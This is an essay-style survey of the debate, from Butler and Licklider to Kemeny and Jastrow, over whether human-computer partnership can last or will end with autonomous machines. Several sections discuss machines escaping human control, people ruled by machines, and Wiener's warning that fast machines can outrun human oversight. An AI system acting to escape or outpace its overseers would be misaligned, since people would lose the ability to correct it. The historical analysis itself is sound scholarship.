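# Human-machine symbiosis: can people and computers remain partners, or does the partnership lead to autonomous machines?

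## The claim that people and computers can live as permanent partners

Human-machine symbiosis is the idea that people and computers can form a close partnership in which each does what the other cannot do well. People move about, perceive the world and keep the machines running, while computers remember and calculate. The term comes from biology, where it means two different kinds of organism living in close association. Since the 1960s, writers on computing have disagreed about how long the partnership could last. The American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider, in *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), foresaw a long and creative period of joint work, though probably not a permanent one. John Kemeny, a mathematician and president of Dartmouth College, expected a lasting union of two species that could not survive without each other. The NASA scientist Robert Jastrow described Kemeny's view in *Toward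 an Intelligence Beyond Man's*, a late-1970s essay in Time, and replied that the partnership would not last very long.

The case for permanence has four steps:

1. People are better than computers at perceiving and moving, and computers are better than people at remembering and calculating.
2. Each needs what the other supplies.
3. This difference in abilities will persist.
4. So the partnership will last.

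### Why the argument depends on premise 3

Premises 1 and 2 describe the situation at a given date, but the conclusion is about all later dates, and only premise 3 connects the two.

People and machines can complement each other without remaining partners permanently. Before electronic computers, offices and laboratories employed people to work through long calculations on mechanical desk calculators. The machine did the arithmetic, while the operator decided which numbers to enter next and wrote down the results. Together they did better than either could alone. Then engineers built computers that stored their own instructions and intermediate results, and these took over the operator's part of the work as well.

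Premise 1 had solid support when the debate began. MIT Technology Review's *Intelligent Machines* points out that people make errors in detailed arithmetic, recalling long sequences and repeating actions precisely, tasks that the natural world never demands of them. *Robots Among Us* puts human longhand calculation at about one digit a second, despite the brain's tens of billions of neurons, and contrasts this with perception and navigation, at which people excel. Computers showed the reverse pattern. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1978), the roboticist Hans Moravec reported that the most disappointing results were in seeing, hearing and common sense reasoning, though some programs could do very simple visual inspection, such as deciding whether a screw was at the end of a shaft.

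Licklider instead proposed that people set the goals, form the hypotheses and judge the results, while the machine does the routine work in between. Progress in machines could end one division of labor without ending the other. A computer that learned to see and handle objects would remove the human lead in perception and movement, yet people might still set its goals. A computer that planned superbly but had no body would still need people to do physical work.

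Premise 2 does not follow from premise 1, since two parties can differ without needing each other. The difference makes computers need people largely because of maintenance. Someone has to find a failed part, reach it and replace it, which takes perception and movement. People's need for computers is looser. They want fast calculation and reliable memory for their own purposes, and how badly they need them depends on the purpose.

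Whether the difference will persist depends on what causes it. Moravec blamed a shortage of computing power. He estimated that the machines of the 1970s were a hundred thousand to a million times too slow to match the human nervous system at the functions evolution had specialised it for. If he was right about the cause, the human lead is temporary, provided that engineers keep building faster machines and learn to program them. Someone who thinks the lead is permanent needs a cause that faster machines and better programming would not remove. The lack of a living body may be one. If understanding depends on having lived in a body, a machine without one will always lack something. But this is a substantial claim about understanding, and it does not follow from the fact that computers currently see badly.

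Several early critics thought premise 3 implausible on its face. The Harvard Crimson (1968) reported that Marvin Minsky, who headed the Artificial Intelligence Lab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, considered it unreasonable to suppose that machines would come close to human intelligence and then stop. Jastrow argued that computer power had grown tenfold every eight years since 1946, while human intelligence was changing slowly, if at all. These arguments cast doubt on the premise but do not refute it. Growth in computing power is not the same as growth in the ability to see or judge, and a critic of Jastrow in The New York Review of Books objected that even a real trend towards greater intelligence in the history of life would not guarantee a transition from people to machines. The critics of permanence must therefore also show that machines will acquire the abilities for which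 they now depend on people.

Defenders can also fall back on a weaker premise, that people will stay ahead of machines at something, though not necessarily at perception and movement. This premise is harder to refute, because defenders can name another task each time a machine takes one over. But it is also less useful, since nobody can test it until defenders commit to an ability and a date.

An economic argument for permanent partnership does not require people to be better than machines at any task. A party has a comparative advantage in a task when it gives up less other work to do it than the other party would. People might then keep some work because the machines' time is worth more elsewhere. The argument requires a lasting difference in how much other work each gives up to do a task, and it does not establish how much people's work would pay.

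### What the biological words mean when one partner is a computer

Licklider's example of symbiosis was the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it. The tree needs the insect to reproduce, and the insect needs the tree for food because its larva lives and feeds in the ovary of the fig.

Biologists call a symbiosis a mutualism if both partners benefit and parasitism if one benefits and harms the other. A partnership is obligate for a partner that cannot survive without it and facultative for one that can. The fig and its insect form a mutualism that is obligate for both, but a partnership can also be obligate for one partner and facultative for the other.

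The word "symbiosis" applies only loosely to people and computers, because by the usual criteria a computer is not an organism. Kemeny argued that it should perhaps count as one, citing traits such as metabolism, reproduction and individuality. A review of his book in Creative Computing (1976) noted how far this departs from the accepted definition of a living species. This objection does not settle whether the partnership can be permanent, because exchange and dependence can exist between a person and a machine whether or not the machine is alive.

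Mutualism is harder to establish because both sides must benefit. For people, there is a fairly clear test, which is to compare what they can do with and without the computer. Biologists measure benefit by survival and offspring, and computers have no offspring except those that people manufacture. But people build more of the machines that serve them well, so the partnership does help computers multiply in a weak sense. The four-step argument does not depend on whether anything can be good or bad for a computer itself.

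Writers have discussed both computers and people as possible parasites. Kemeny addressed the popular fear that the computer was the parasite, and held that human understanding and foresight could keep the relationship beneficial to people. Moravec expected the first societies in space to consist of cooperating people and machines, but thought the human part would later become a "parasitic drag" on the self-improving machines.

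In biological terms, the partnership is obligate for computers, because people supply their electricity and spare parts and build each new generation. It is facultative for the human species, which lived without computers until the middle of the twentieth century. But a patient whose heart depends on a computer-controlled pacemaker may be unable to survive without it, and a large city that runs its water, food deliveries and payments through computers could not switch them off without serious harm. The species would survive the loss of computers, but it might not keep its present numbers or way of life.

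The relationship between people and computers is therefore more lopsided than the one between the fig and its insect. Kemeny's picture of two species, each wholly dependent on the other, fits computers much better than people, at least under the strict definition. These labels could also change. If computers achieved machine autonomy, meaning that they could sense, decide, act and maintain themselves without human help, the partnership would become facultative for them. People might by then depend on computers more than they do now, and the dependence would run the other way. Biologists have their own theories about whether either kind of need holds partners together.

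### Useful, transitional or lasting

The word "symbiosis" covers three claims that need different evidence: that the partnership is useful, that it is a stage leading to artificial intelligence, and that it is a lasting form of coexistence.

Usefulness is the most modest of these. Licklider expected the partnership to perform intellectual work much more effectively than a person alone, and *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), a review of research on human-AI collaboration, describes his aims as still relevant. Outperforming an unaided person is a fairly easy standard to meet, but complementarity requires the pair to outperform the unaided machine too. Someone who uses a pocket calculator but occasionally replaces its answer with a hunch will probably do better than with pencil and paper, but worse than the calculator alone. Even a pair that meets both standards shows only that the partnership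 is useful under present conditions.

The claim that the partnership is a stage can mean that it comes before artificial intelligence or that it helps to bring artificial intelligence about. Licklider made the first claim. He thought machines might eventually outdo the human brain in most of its functions, and he allowed, for the sake of argument, 15 years to use the partnership, though he said it might be 10 or 500. Moravec's *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine* (1978) describes how the partnership could help to bring artificial intelligence about. Engineers were already designing most new computers with the help of other computers, and he expected these design aids to improve as the machines became smarter. If he was right, a productive partnership would hasten its own replacement, so evidence of its success would also be evidence against its permanence.

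The strongest claim is that people and computers can coexist permanently. This requires a stable partnership, which lasts because neither partner would do better by replacing the other, even as both change. A partnership that continues only because engineers have not yet finished replacing the human partner is not stable in this sense, even if it lasts for decades. The two cases could look much the same to an observer during those decades, which is one reason the dispute has been so hard to settle.

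Someone who thinks the partnership is useful can believe either that it is a stage or that it will last. These beliefs conflict only if the artificial intelligence at the end of the stage no longer needs people. Much research on joint work takes no position on whether the partnership will last. It aims at intelligence amplification, which means using computers to increase people's mental abilities rather than building machines that think alone. Such research could succeed completely without showing whether the partnership is permanent.

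### How the partnership could end

Predictions that the partnership will end also differ about what will happen. In one, machines maintain and reproduce themselves without needing anything from people, so premise 2 becomes false for the machines. Moravec expected this to happen first in space, where keeping people alive is expensive. He imagined robot factories in the asteroids that would mine their own materials and assemble more robots.

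People could also come to account for a small share of all activity while remaining necessary, and without declining in number. Moravec distinguished these outcomes, writing that the number of people in space industry would not necessarily fall before they ceased to be needed, but that the machines would multiply faster. If a settlement starts with 100 people and 100 machines, and the machines double every ten years while the human population stays the same, then after a century there are 102,400 machines and people make up about one in a thousand of the combined population. All 100 people may still have useful work that no machine does as well. The four-step argument could be sound for this settlement, and the partnership could last indefinitely, because the argument's premises don't concern the relative numbers of people and machines.

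People might instead keep working but no longer make the decisions. Licklider saw an early form of this in large computer-centred control systems, where the operators mainly performed functions that engineers had found infeasible to automate. He called these systems "humanly extended machines" rather than symbiotic, since people were there more to help than to be helped. Premise 1 does little to rule this out if the human advantage lies in perception and movement. People who see and handle things better than machines do would be given that work whoever set the goals, and Licklider expected people to set the goals "at least in the early years".

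Each of these outcomes would leave different evidence. A data centre that ran for years without a human visit would be some evidence that people had become unnecessary, though it might still depend on workers in parts factories and power stations. A shrinking human share would show up in counts of people, machines and output. A loss of human control over decisions would be harder to detect, because employment and wages could hold steady. An investigator would have to establish who sets a system's goals and whether anyone can still overrule it in practice.

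## 1863 to 1962: the first proposals for dividing work between people and machines

People worried about losing control of machines long before they had computers. In June 1863 the English writer Samuel Butler, then living in New Zealand, sent a letter to The Press, a Christchurch newspaper, under the name Cellarius. He had obtained Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* soon after arriving in the colony, and his letter, *Darwin Among the Machines*, applied its theory to watches and steam engines. He argued that people keep and improve the machines that serve them and abandon the rest, so usefulness to people does for machines what natural selection does for animals and plants. Butler thought machines were advancing much faster than living things, and he expected them eventually to rule.

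### How machines could rule people while still needing them

Butler expected machines to rule people while still depending on them. In the letter he called the interests of people and machines inseparable and said that machines relied entirely on people to continue their species. He nevertheless predicted that people would become to machines what horses and dogs are to people. They would feed the machines, repair them and assemble new ones, and the machines would treat them kindly because they needed the work. Butler wavered on whether this need would last. He wrote that people would always make the new machines, and a little later that machines might develop reproductive organs of their own. Machines could rule in either case, since farmers depend on their animals and still decide what happens to them. A partnership could therefore be permanent, with neither side able to survive without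 the other, and still leave people subordinate.

Butler recalled in a preface to his satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872) that the letter was the first part of the book to be written. The people of Erewhon, an imaginary country, have destroyed most of their machinery after reading a treatise against it, which three chapters reproduce. Its author takes up the objection that machines cannot be a form of life because they have no reproductive system. He replies in *The Machines* that red clover has a reproductive system even though it needs the bumblebee to fertilise it. The bee is part of that system, he argues, and people are part of the reproductive system of machines in the same way. No steam engine ever built another, but specialised machines make each part of a steam engine, and people put the parts together.

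The clover shows that an organism can reproduce while depending on another species for part of the work. The comparison is weaker on control, because a manufacturer decides which engines to build and can stop building them, while a bee does not choose which clover to propagate with next year's crop in mind. The treatise answers that anyone who neglects machinery or uses inferior machines falls behind competitors, so each person has a reason to keep improving machines whatever the effect on people as a whole. Even stopping together would be unsafe, because people adopt a machine for convenience and cannot give it up once it has allowed their numbers to grow. The concluding chapter observes that steam power had enabled such growth, and that suddenly withdrawing it would be like doubling the population without any more food.

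The treatise also anticipates the dispute over perception. *The Book of the Machines*, the chapter in which it opens, concedes that machines still received impressions only through human senses. When one locomotive whistled and another moved out of its way, it was the second locomotive's driver who heard the whistle. But the author could imagine a day when machines would be built to hear for themselves. He could also imagine them learning to handle emergencies, which they then handled badly. Engineers were already adding devices by which a steam engine oiled itself and regulated its own speed, and he saw no reason for them to stop there. This is an objection to premise 3 of the argument for permanence, that the difference in abilities will persist, though it rests on a trend and a very long horizon, for which the author allowed a hundred thousand years.

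Erewhon contains one serious reply, from a writer who held that machines are extra limbs. In his view, a spade lengthens the forearm, a pocketbook holds part of its owner's memory, and a train is a foot that five hundred people can own at once. If he is right, people and their machines form a single organism, so there is nothing separate for people to become partners with or lose control to. Butler based several pages of the novel on an earlier article in which he had treated machines "from a different point of view", so he had worked out more than one side of the question himself.

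The reply that machines are limbs fits a spade better than a steam engine. The critic of machinery had already pointed out that the bread and meat a digger eats power the spade, while a steam engine burns its own fuel. A tool that stops when its user stops can reasonably count as a limb, but the comparison is weaker for a machine that keeps running after its user has gone home, and it gets weaker as the machine does more of the deciding. Even the defender of machines worried that the human body might wither until a person was "nothing but soul and mechanism".

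### Assigning tasks by comparing abilities

By the middle of the twentieth century, engineers had to decide which jobs in air traffic control should go to controllers and which to equipment. These jobs included following aircraft, predicting their positions, noticing conflicts and passing on instructions. In 1951 the American psychologist Paul Fitts and his colleagues proposed a way to decide in *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System*. They listed what people did better than machines and what machines did better than people, and engineers still call this the Fitts list.

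| People did better at | Machines did better at |
|---|---|
| detecting very small amounts of light or sound | responding quickly to signals, and applying great force smoothly and precisely |
| perceiving patterns of light or sound | repetitive, routine tasks |
| improvising and using flexible procedures | storing information briefly and then erasing it completely |
| storing large amounts of information for long periods and recalling relevant facts | deductive reasoning, including calculation |
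| inductive reasoning | doing many different things at once |
| exercising judgment | |

A designer using the list breaks a job into tasks, identifies the main ability each task requires, and assigns the task to whichever side is better at it. The standard criticism is that the list goes out of date as machines improve. Memory is the clearest example. In 1951, long-term storage and recall of relevant facts was one of the six human advantages on the list, and the only kind of memory at which machines were better was short-term storage. Later writers who divided work between people and computers assigned memory to the computer.

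Fitts and his colleagues had limited their claim by comparing people with "present-day machines". Treating the comparison as a law is a mistake, but designers can easily make it because a large control system takes years to build and stays in use for decades. The psychologist Nehemiah Jordan made a more fundamental objection in 1963. To compare a person with a machine at a task, an engineer has to describe the task in terms that apply to both, and engineers can probably build a machine for any task described that precisely. On this view, any task in the human column could move to the machine column once someone defines it well enough. Jordan concluded that designers should stop comparing people with machines and ask how each could support the other.

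### A partnership in thinking

In the spring and summer of 1957, Licklider tried to record what he did during the hours he regarded as work. He found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think: looking for information, calculating, plotting graphs, and teaching an assistant to plot them. Once, he wanted to compare six experiments on how background noise affects the intelligibility of speech. No two experimenters had measured the noise in the same way, so he spent several hours converting their figures to a common form. He then saw what he needed to know in a few seconds. He also noticed that he had been choosing problems largely by whether the clerical work was manageable.

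If preparation took 85 per cent of Licklider's time, it filled 34 hours of a forty-hour week and left six for thinking. A computer that did all the preparation instantly would let him think for the whole forty, nearly seven times as long. The real gain would be smaller, because he would have to tell the computer what to prepare. The evidence is thin, since Licklider was the only subject and kept the record himself. He admitted that the sample was inadequate, and said he hoped his habits were not typical but feared that they were. Even a perfect record could show only that much of technical work was clerical, not whether machines would later take over the remaining 15 per cent.

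Licklider's division of the work follows from the record. People would set the goals, ask the questions, think of possible mechanisms, and judge the results. They would also contribute vague but useful memories, such as roughly where somebody had published something relevant shortly after the Second World War. The computer would turn hypotheses into testable models, run the models against data, and plot the results in whatever form the person wanted. It would also make simple evaluations of proposed actions when there was enough information for a statistical analysis. It would help recognise patterns and relevance, but with "a clearly secondary status".

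Licklider also proposed that people deal with unlikely events, because many individually unlikely events can together be quite likely. If a system can go wrong in a thousand ways, and each has a one in ten thousand chance of occurring on a given day, something will go wrong on nearly one day in ten. Programmers at that time had to foresee every alternative. A computer stopped when something unforeseen happened, but a person could improvise.

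Licklider's human partner sits at a desk, and the important human abilities are choosing what to investigate and judging whether the answers are good. Because this work doesn't require moving around or handling objects, progress in machine reasoning threatens the partnership more than progress in robotics does.

Licklider placed symbiosis between two other arrangements. In the first, which the engineer J. D. North had called "mechanically extended man", a person supplies the direction and the machine only extends an arm or an eye, much as in Erewhon's theory of machines as limbs. In the second, "humanly extended machines", operators do whatever engineers could not automate. The boundary between symbiosis and these semi-automatic systems is less clear than Licklider's terms suggest, because handling unlikely events was already one of the operator's most important functions in existing systems,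 and he gave the human partner in a symbiosis the same job. The difference must therefore lie in who sets the goals and the standard of success.

Computers in SAGE, the American air-defence network, already suggested courses of action to their operators. Licklider conceded that when a suggestion agreed with the operator's own intuition, it could be hard to separate the computer's contribution from the operator's. If an operator accepted every suggestion, an observer might not be able to tell whether the operator was still exercising judgment.

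### What stood in the way, and how long the partnership had

The computers that Licklider needed did not exist in 1960. A large machine was too fast and too expensive to sit idle while one person thought, so he wanted many users to share it. He pictured "thinking centers" in ten or fifteen years that would combine a library with a shared computer and connect to one another over fast communication lines. Storing any sizable part of the technical literature in computer memory would take billions of bits and, at existing prices, billions of dollars, so he expected people to keep using books.

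Stored information also had to be quick to find. Licklider favoured the trie, a branching structure devised by the computer scientist Edward Fredkin. The computer reads an item's name one letter at a time, taking a branch for each, until it reaches the information. Names that begin with the same letters share their first branches, so a user who half remembers a name can look through nearby names.

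Communication between people and computers was also poor. Most computers offered nothing better than an electric typewriter, and Licklider wanted a surface on which both the person and the computer could draw and write. Machines could recognise spoken digits with 98 per cent accuracy, but he estimated that they would need a vocabulary of about 2,000 words to work closely with people. Some organisations thought they could achieve this in five years.

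Licklider suspected that language was the most serious obstacle. People usually tell one another what to achieve and leave the method open, while programmers had to specify every step. Licklider saw two ways to narrow the gap. Operators could combine ready-made routines by calling them by name, or computers could work out their own procedures for reaching a goal. A computer that did the latter would be a better partner, but it would also take over some of the problem-solving that Licklider had assigned to people, and to that extent bring the end of the partnership closer.

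Licklider accepted that the partnership would end. He conceded thinking in the "distant future" to machines alone, partly to avoid an argument with enthusiasts for artificial intelligence, among whom he seems to have counted himself. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines would not do much militarily significant thinking on their own until 1980. Licklider set aside five of the intervening years to develop the partnership, which left 15 to use it. He allowed that the 15 might be 10 or 500, so the figure was hardly a forecast. His proposal required only that the partnership last long enough to justify developing it, and on his account even ten years would have been enough.

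### Brains, eyes, hands and legs

Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, published a different account in the same year. The editors of an anniversary volume for his business school had asked him whether machines would manage the corporation, and he answered by describing business in 1985. Langlois (2002) quotes the essay at length in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*. Simon thought that people had already lost most of their advantage over machines as a source of power, and much of their advantage in simple, repetitive work that coordinated eye and hand. He saw their remaining advantages as the brain's flexible problem-solving, the flexible use of senses and hands, and the use of legs to carry this whole system where it was needed, "on rough terrain as well as smooth".

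Simon put the brain first on this list of human advantages, but he expected people to lose their mental advantage before their physical one. He wrote that it would be surprising if machines did not match the brain's problem-solving within a decade, and that engineers were much further from replacing "the eyes, the hands, and the legs". If he was right, the abilities on which Licklider built his partnership would be among the first to lose their special value. The human partner would then be useful mainly for going to a broken machine in an awkward place, seeing what was wrong and fixing it.

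Simon's forecast went further. He predicted that within "much less than twenty-five years" machines would be technically capable of replacing people in every function in an organisation, presumably including those that need eyes, hands and legs. He did not infer that organisations would do without people, because, he argued, what machines can do does not settle how people will use them. He reasoned from comparative advantage that if computers are a thousand times faster than bookkeepers but only a hundred times faster than stenographers, a business will employ fewer bookkeepers and more stenographers, although the computer is better at both jobs. A RAND Corporation paper, *What have computers to do with management?* (1959), had already suggested that as programmers solved the technical problems, the choice between a person and a computer would depend less on feasibility and more on economic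 and other consequences.

Simon's technical forecast was wrong. In 1985 no machine could replace people in every function of an organisation, and in 2002 Langlois judged that engineers were still far from duplicating human perception and movement. He thought that whether computers had duplicated human problem-solving depended on what one counts as duplication. He still thought the essay held up remarkably well, because its account of who does what was based on relative advantages and didn't depend on the dates. That is a fair defence of the economic argument, but it doesn't apply to the claim about capability, which Simon made separately and with a deadline.

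Simon also saw that a machine can do without a human ability if someone changes its surroundings. A designer can build a device that adapts to a complicated environment, or can simplify the environment to suit the device. Langlois illustrates this with the American West, which the early explorers crossed on foot because legs cope with almost any ground. Railway companies laid track rather than trying to build a locomotive that could climb over rocks. Legs were still better on rough terrain, but that mattered much less to people travelling between two stations.

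Anyone who argues from perception and movement that the partnership is permanent therefore has to show both that people will remain better at them and that enough of the world will stay irregular for this advantage to matter. Langlois gives some reason to think the world will stay that irregular. Unexpected events easily disrupt fast, inflexible systems, so companies surround them with adaptable people, from maintenance workers to senior managers, who deal with irregularities before they reach the machinery. He thinks this moves uncertainty elsewhere in the organisation but never removes it.

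### Machines that act faster than people can judge

Licklider's partnership depends on people evaluating what the machine does. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication, doubted that people could always do this in time. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) attacked the common belief that machines must remain subject to people because people made them. He complained that those who believed this had dismissed Butler's prediction too easily. Butler's machines had only power, but the new ones could also think and communicate to a degree.

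Wiener's argument does not require a machine to be more intelligent than its operator. People may in principle be able to understand everything a machine does, but if understanding takes longer than the task, it comes too late for them to intervene. A driver with working brakes will still hit a wall if he sees it too late. Wiener added that the power to intervene is useless unless the operator knows that intervention is necessary. He compared an operator without this information to a patient whose muscles are sound but who cannot stand because he cannot sense the position of his body.

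In one of Wiener's slower-moving examples, an owner sets a bottle factory to produce as much as possible. By the time he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier, the unsold stock has ruined him. The factory did exactly what he asked, but his goal left out the condition that somebody should want the bottles. Wiener saw the same danger in a machine that learned to fight wars by playing war games. If the game's rules for victory did not match what the country wanted, the machine might win on points even if the country did not survive.

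Wiener argued that learning made matters worse because it weakened the programmer's understanding of how the machine reached its decisions. His evidence was a checkers program that, after 10 to 20 hours of working and training, could clearly outplay the person who had programmed it. Arthur Samuel, who wrote IBM's checkers program, replied in Science later the same year that a machine has no will of its own, and that its apparent intentions come from the programmer, directly or through rules the programmer supplied. Samuel (1981), in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, praised another of Wiener's papers as level-headed in contrast with the one from 1960.

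Samuel's objection works against the idea that machines might rebel, which Wiener's references to Butler and to slavery suggest. It is weaker against the argument about time. The bottle factory has no will either, and its instructions came from its owner, yet he may still discover his mistake too late to correct it. Tracing every intention back to a person does not help him discover it in time.

Licklider thought the partnership was valuable because people and computers differ in useful ways, since computers are fast and people are flexible. Wiener, by contrast, expected disastrous results wherever people coupled two agencies essentially foreign to each other, and a difference in speed could make them foreign. Both men could be right about different jobs. A scientist who asks for a graph can study it for as long as she likes. An officer with ten minutes to respond to an attack, Licklider's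 example of the need for speech recognition, may have no time to check the computer's reasoning, however good the display.

Wiener wrote that, for a long time at least, there would always be some level at which the brain was better than the machine, "even though this level may shift upwards and upwards". Defenders of permanent partnership could accept this as a version of their own view, but it gives them little support, because a person can be better than a machine at the highest level of planning and still be too slow to stop it.

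### Using better tools to build better tools

Engineers could respond to Wiener by making people faster and better informed. Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute in California, set out a programme for doing so in *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962). He wanted to increase people's ability to understand and solve complicated problems, an aim that later writers called intelligence amplification. He thought people had always relied on language, tools, methods and training to solve problems, and that a change in one of these could make changes in the others worthwhile.

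Engelbart showed this by making a tool worse. He taped a pencil to a brick and compared writing with it to ordinary handwriting and to typing. The brick made writing slow and clumsy, and he asked how scholarship and record-keeping would have developed if every pencil had been that heavy. People would have written less and developed different ways of working, and perhaps of thinking. He inferred that a tool much better than the pencil might also change how people work, as well as speed it up. For example, a writer who could rearrange a text instantly on a screen might try many orders before settling on one.

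The Fitts list treats human abilities as fixed quantities that a designer can look up. Engelbart thought they depended on the available tools and training, so people could improve as well as machines. If he was right, critics of permanent partnership should compare improved machines with people who use them, rather than with people whose abilities stay the same, though the people may not improve as fast as the machines.

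Engelbart proposed starting with computer programmers. They worked on hard problems that they could often tackle alone, and tools that helped them would also help the researchers building them. Each improvement could then contribute to the next. If a team took ten months to build one set of tools, and each set cut the time needed to build the next by a fifth, the second set would take eight months and the third a little over six.

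The arithmetic is the same however the team divides the work between its people and its computers. Engelbart's plan gave people the central role because in 1962 only they could decide what a better tool would be and write the programs for it. But computers gain new abilities through programming, including the ability to program. Vernor Vinge later listed amplifying human intelligence among the possible routes to an intelligence greater than any person's.

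## 1966 to 1981: computers as a second species that depends on people

John Kemeny took the biology more literally than Licklider, who had used the fig tree and its insect as an analogy. In October 1971 Kemeny gave three evening lectures at the American Museum of Natural History in New York on "Man and the Computer: A New Symbiotic Partnership". According to Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *President Kemeny Giving New York Lecture Series* (1971), the lectures covered the coming of the computer, learning to live together, and "symbiotic evolution". Kemeny was mainly concerned that people had given very little attention to how they and machines might best cooperate. He expanded the lectures into a book, *Man and the Computer* (1972), in which he asks whether the computer is a new species and whether it is good for people.

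### Six tests for a species

Kemeny based his case for calling the computer a species on six traits, which Creative Computing lists as metabolism, locomotion, reproduction, individuality, intelligence and naturalness. A large computer of 1972 had some of these only with human help. People generated its electricity and wired the building, it moved only when people moved it, and people designed and built its successors. Butler applied his reasoning about the clover and its bees to reproduction, but it could also cover feeding and movement.

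A computer can count as a species even if it needs people's help, just as the fig's pollinator is a species although it cannot live without the fig. But the six tests measure how much a computer resembles a living thing, so they cannot settle the dispute over permanence, which is about whether it will go on needing people. A computer might pass all six in 1972 with people's help and pass all six a century later without it.

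### What each partner would supply

Drew (1973) points out in *Review of John G. Kemeny's Man and the Computer* that the partnership Kemeny had in mind depended on time-sharing, in which many people use one computer at virtually the same moment from terminals that are often far away from it. Before time-sharing, a person might wait days for an answer. Licklider had imagined a commander trying to direct a battle under those conditions. The commander would formulate a problem one day, spend the next day with a programmer, and get 47 seconds of calculation the following week, after the battle was over.

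Kemeny had helped to build a time-sharing system at Dartmouth and to write BASIC, a programming language that beginners could learn quickly. More than 14,000 people used the Dartmouth computer each year. On one busy day it ran 19,503 jobs, with as many as 111 people using it at once. About 90 per cent of undergraduates learned to program early in their first year, and they used the computer in the natural sciences, the social sciences and even the humanities. This is good evidence that ordinary people could work closely with a computer and wanted to, but not that they could no longer manage without one. Drew complained that "messianic zeal" had kept Kemeny from the critical evaluation promised in Kemeny's preface.

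Kemeny wanted to extend the system to everyone. Turner (1973), in *Man and the Computer*, reports Kemeny's estimate that by 1990 every home could have a computer for the price of a black-and-white television, connected to a national network that would need only nine large machines. People would shop, study and read the news at home, and would no longer need to crowd into cities to do business. Turner, an engineer who had relied on a computer for his doctorate at Dartmouth, thought that storing information and sending it to the right place would be harder than providing the computers.

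The hardware developed differently. *Micro Man*, a book about computers and the evolution of consciousness, describes machines that had become small, cheap, reliable and plentiful, so that a household could own a whole computer rather than a terminal. This affects how people and computers depend on each other. If nine machines served a whole country equally, a small staff could maintain them, but the failure of one would cut off about a ninth of the users. Millions of separate machines need far more maintenance in total, but most of their failures harm only their owners.

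The starkest account of what each side would give comes from Kemeny's opponent Jastrow, who wrote in Time that Kemeny saw the computer as a new form of life "dedicated to pure thought". People would supply its electricity and spare parts and arrange its reproduction. In return, it would look after their social and economic needs in a world too complex for them to manage alone. Each species would depend completely on the other for survival. Reviewers of Kemeny's book described a milder relationship. Turner wrote that people and computers would collaborate to mutual benefit, "each doing his own thing", and Drew described an interaction that could lead to more advanced ways of living. As a critic, Jastrow may have stated Kemeny's view more strongly than Kemeny did, so his report that Kemeny expected complete mutual dependence deserves some caution.

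Jastrow divides the work into physical care of the computer and thought. Other writers, including Simon and Moravec, more clearly contrast human movement and perception with machine memory and calculation. The two divisions overlap because repairs require movement and perception, but caring for a computer also takes power stations, mines and factories. A machine that learned to see and walk would therefore have only part of what it needed to look after itself.

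### Whether the computer is a parasite

Kemeny titled a chapter of his book "Symbiote or Parasite?" He suspected that most people would class the computer as a harmful partner, partly because they feared that huge computers would watch everybody. He replied that computers do only what people tell them, so if governments and large businesses used them to invade people's privacy, the public would have itself to blame for allowing it. He also proposed a private, federally subsidized agency to develop computer systems for public use and help people steer the "symbiotic evolution" with the foresight he thought it needed.

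Kemeny argues that the computer is not a parasite because it pursues nothing of its own. If so, the harm people feared would come from other people who own computers, and calling the computer a partner doesn't protect anyone against them. Kemeny also assumes that people are safe as long as they give the orders, but Wiener's bottle factory did exactly what its owner ordered, and it ruined him. An entity that only follows instructions is also closer to the limbs in *Erewhon* than to a second species, so Kemeny's reassurance somewhat weakens his book's main idea.

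Another passage in the book gives a possible reason for the human contribution to last. Kemeny wrote that the 1960s had shown that teaching computers a higher form of intelligence was vastly harder than some enthusiasts had guessed, and the result was often not worth the effort. He saw no sense in spending several days teaching a computer to do something a person could do in an hour, unless the task had to be repeated over and over.

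Kemeny's argument is about whether teaching a computer saves labour, and it holds even if computers can learn almost anything. Suppose that teaching a computer a task takes 40 hours and that a person does the task in one. If running the computer takes no labour, teaching it starts to save labour after the fortieth repetition. Computers would therefore take the common jobs, and people would keep the rare and varied ones. Kemeny limited his claim to the state of the art at the time, and computers would take more jobs if teaching them took less time. They would also take more if many computers could use what one had learned. The Harvard Crimson had noted in 1968 that "whatever one computer knows, they all know". If a thousand computers each do the task once, the 40 hours of teaching come to 2.4 minutes per job. A job that is rare in any one office may be common enough across a whole country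 to be worth teaching.

### Jastrow's case that the partnership would be short

Jastrow directed NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies when he answered Kemeny in February 1978. He accepted much of Kemeny's picture for the near future. He predicted that in the 1990s the reasoning power of computers would begin to match that of the human brain, and that "ultra-intelligent machines" would then work alongside the best human minds on all the serious problems of the day. The machines would contribute brute reasoning power and the people intuition. What he denied was that this would be the final arrangement: "The partnership will not last very long." His argument has four steps:

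1. Computer intelligence is growing by leaps and bounds, with no natural limit in sight.
2. The human brain has not changed in overall size for 100,000 years, and a skull of fixed size can hold only so much.
3. So computers will overtake people.
4. So the partnership will end.

Jastrow supported step 1 by saying that computing power had grown tenfold every eight years since 1946. In a Penthouse interview the same year, excerpted in Afflictor's *I Say That Computers, As We Call Them, Are A Newly Emerging Form Of Life*, he said it had grown tenfold every seven years since 1950. The difference is unimportant because both rates give a ten-thousandfold increase by 1978. Step 3 requires growth to continue only until computing power passes the human level, so the possibility of an undiscovered limit also matters little.

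Step 1 is weak because it moves from power to intelligence. Jastrow tried to connect the two by arguing that engineers could program a computer with whatever useful drives it lacked. His example was Arthur Samuel's checkers program. Samuel had two computers play each other, and they learned slowly until he made them search more moves ahead whenever they were losing. After that they learned quickly, and one of them beat him. Jastrow called this programming in the will to win. We could equally call it a rule about how long to search, and Samuel himself held that a machine has no will of its own. The example does show that a programmer can produce some of the effects of motivation without any feeling, which is all Jastrow needed. But checkers has fixed rules and a clear winner, and getting better at it doesn't teach a computer to deal with a flooded basement or a strike at the power station.

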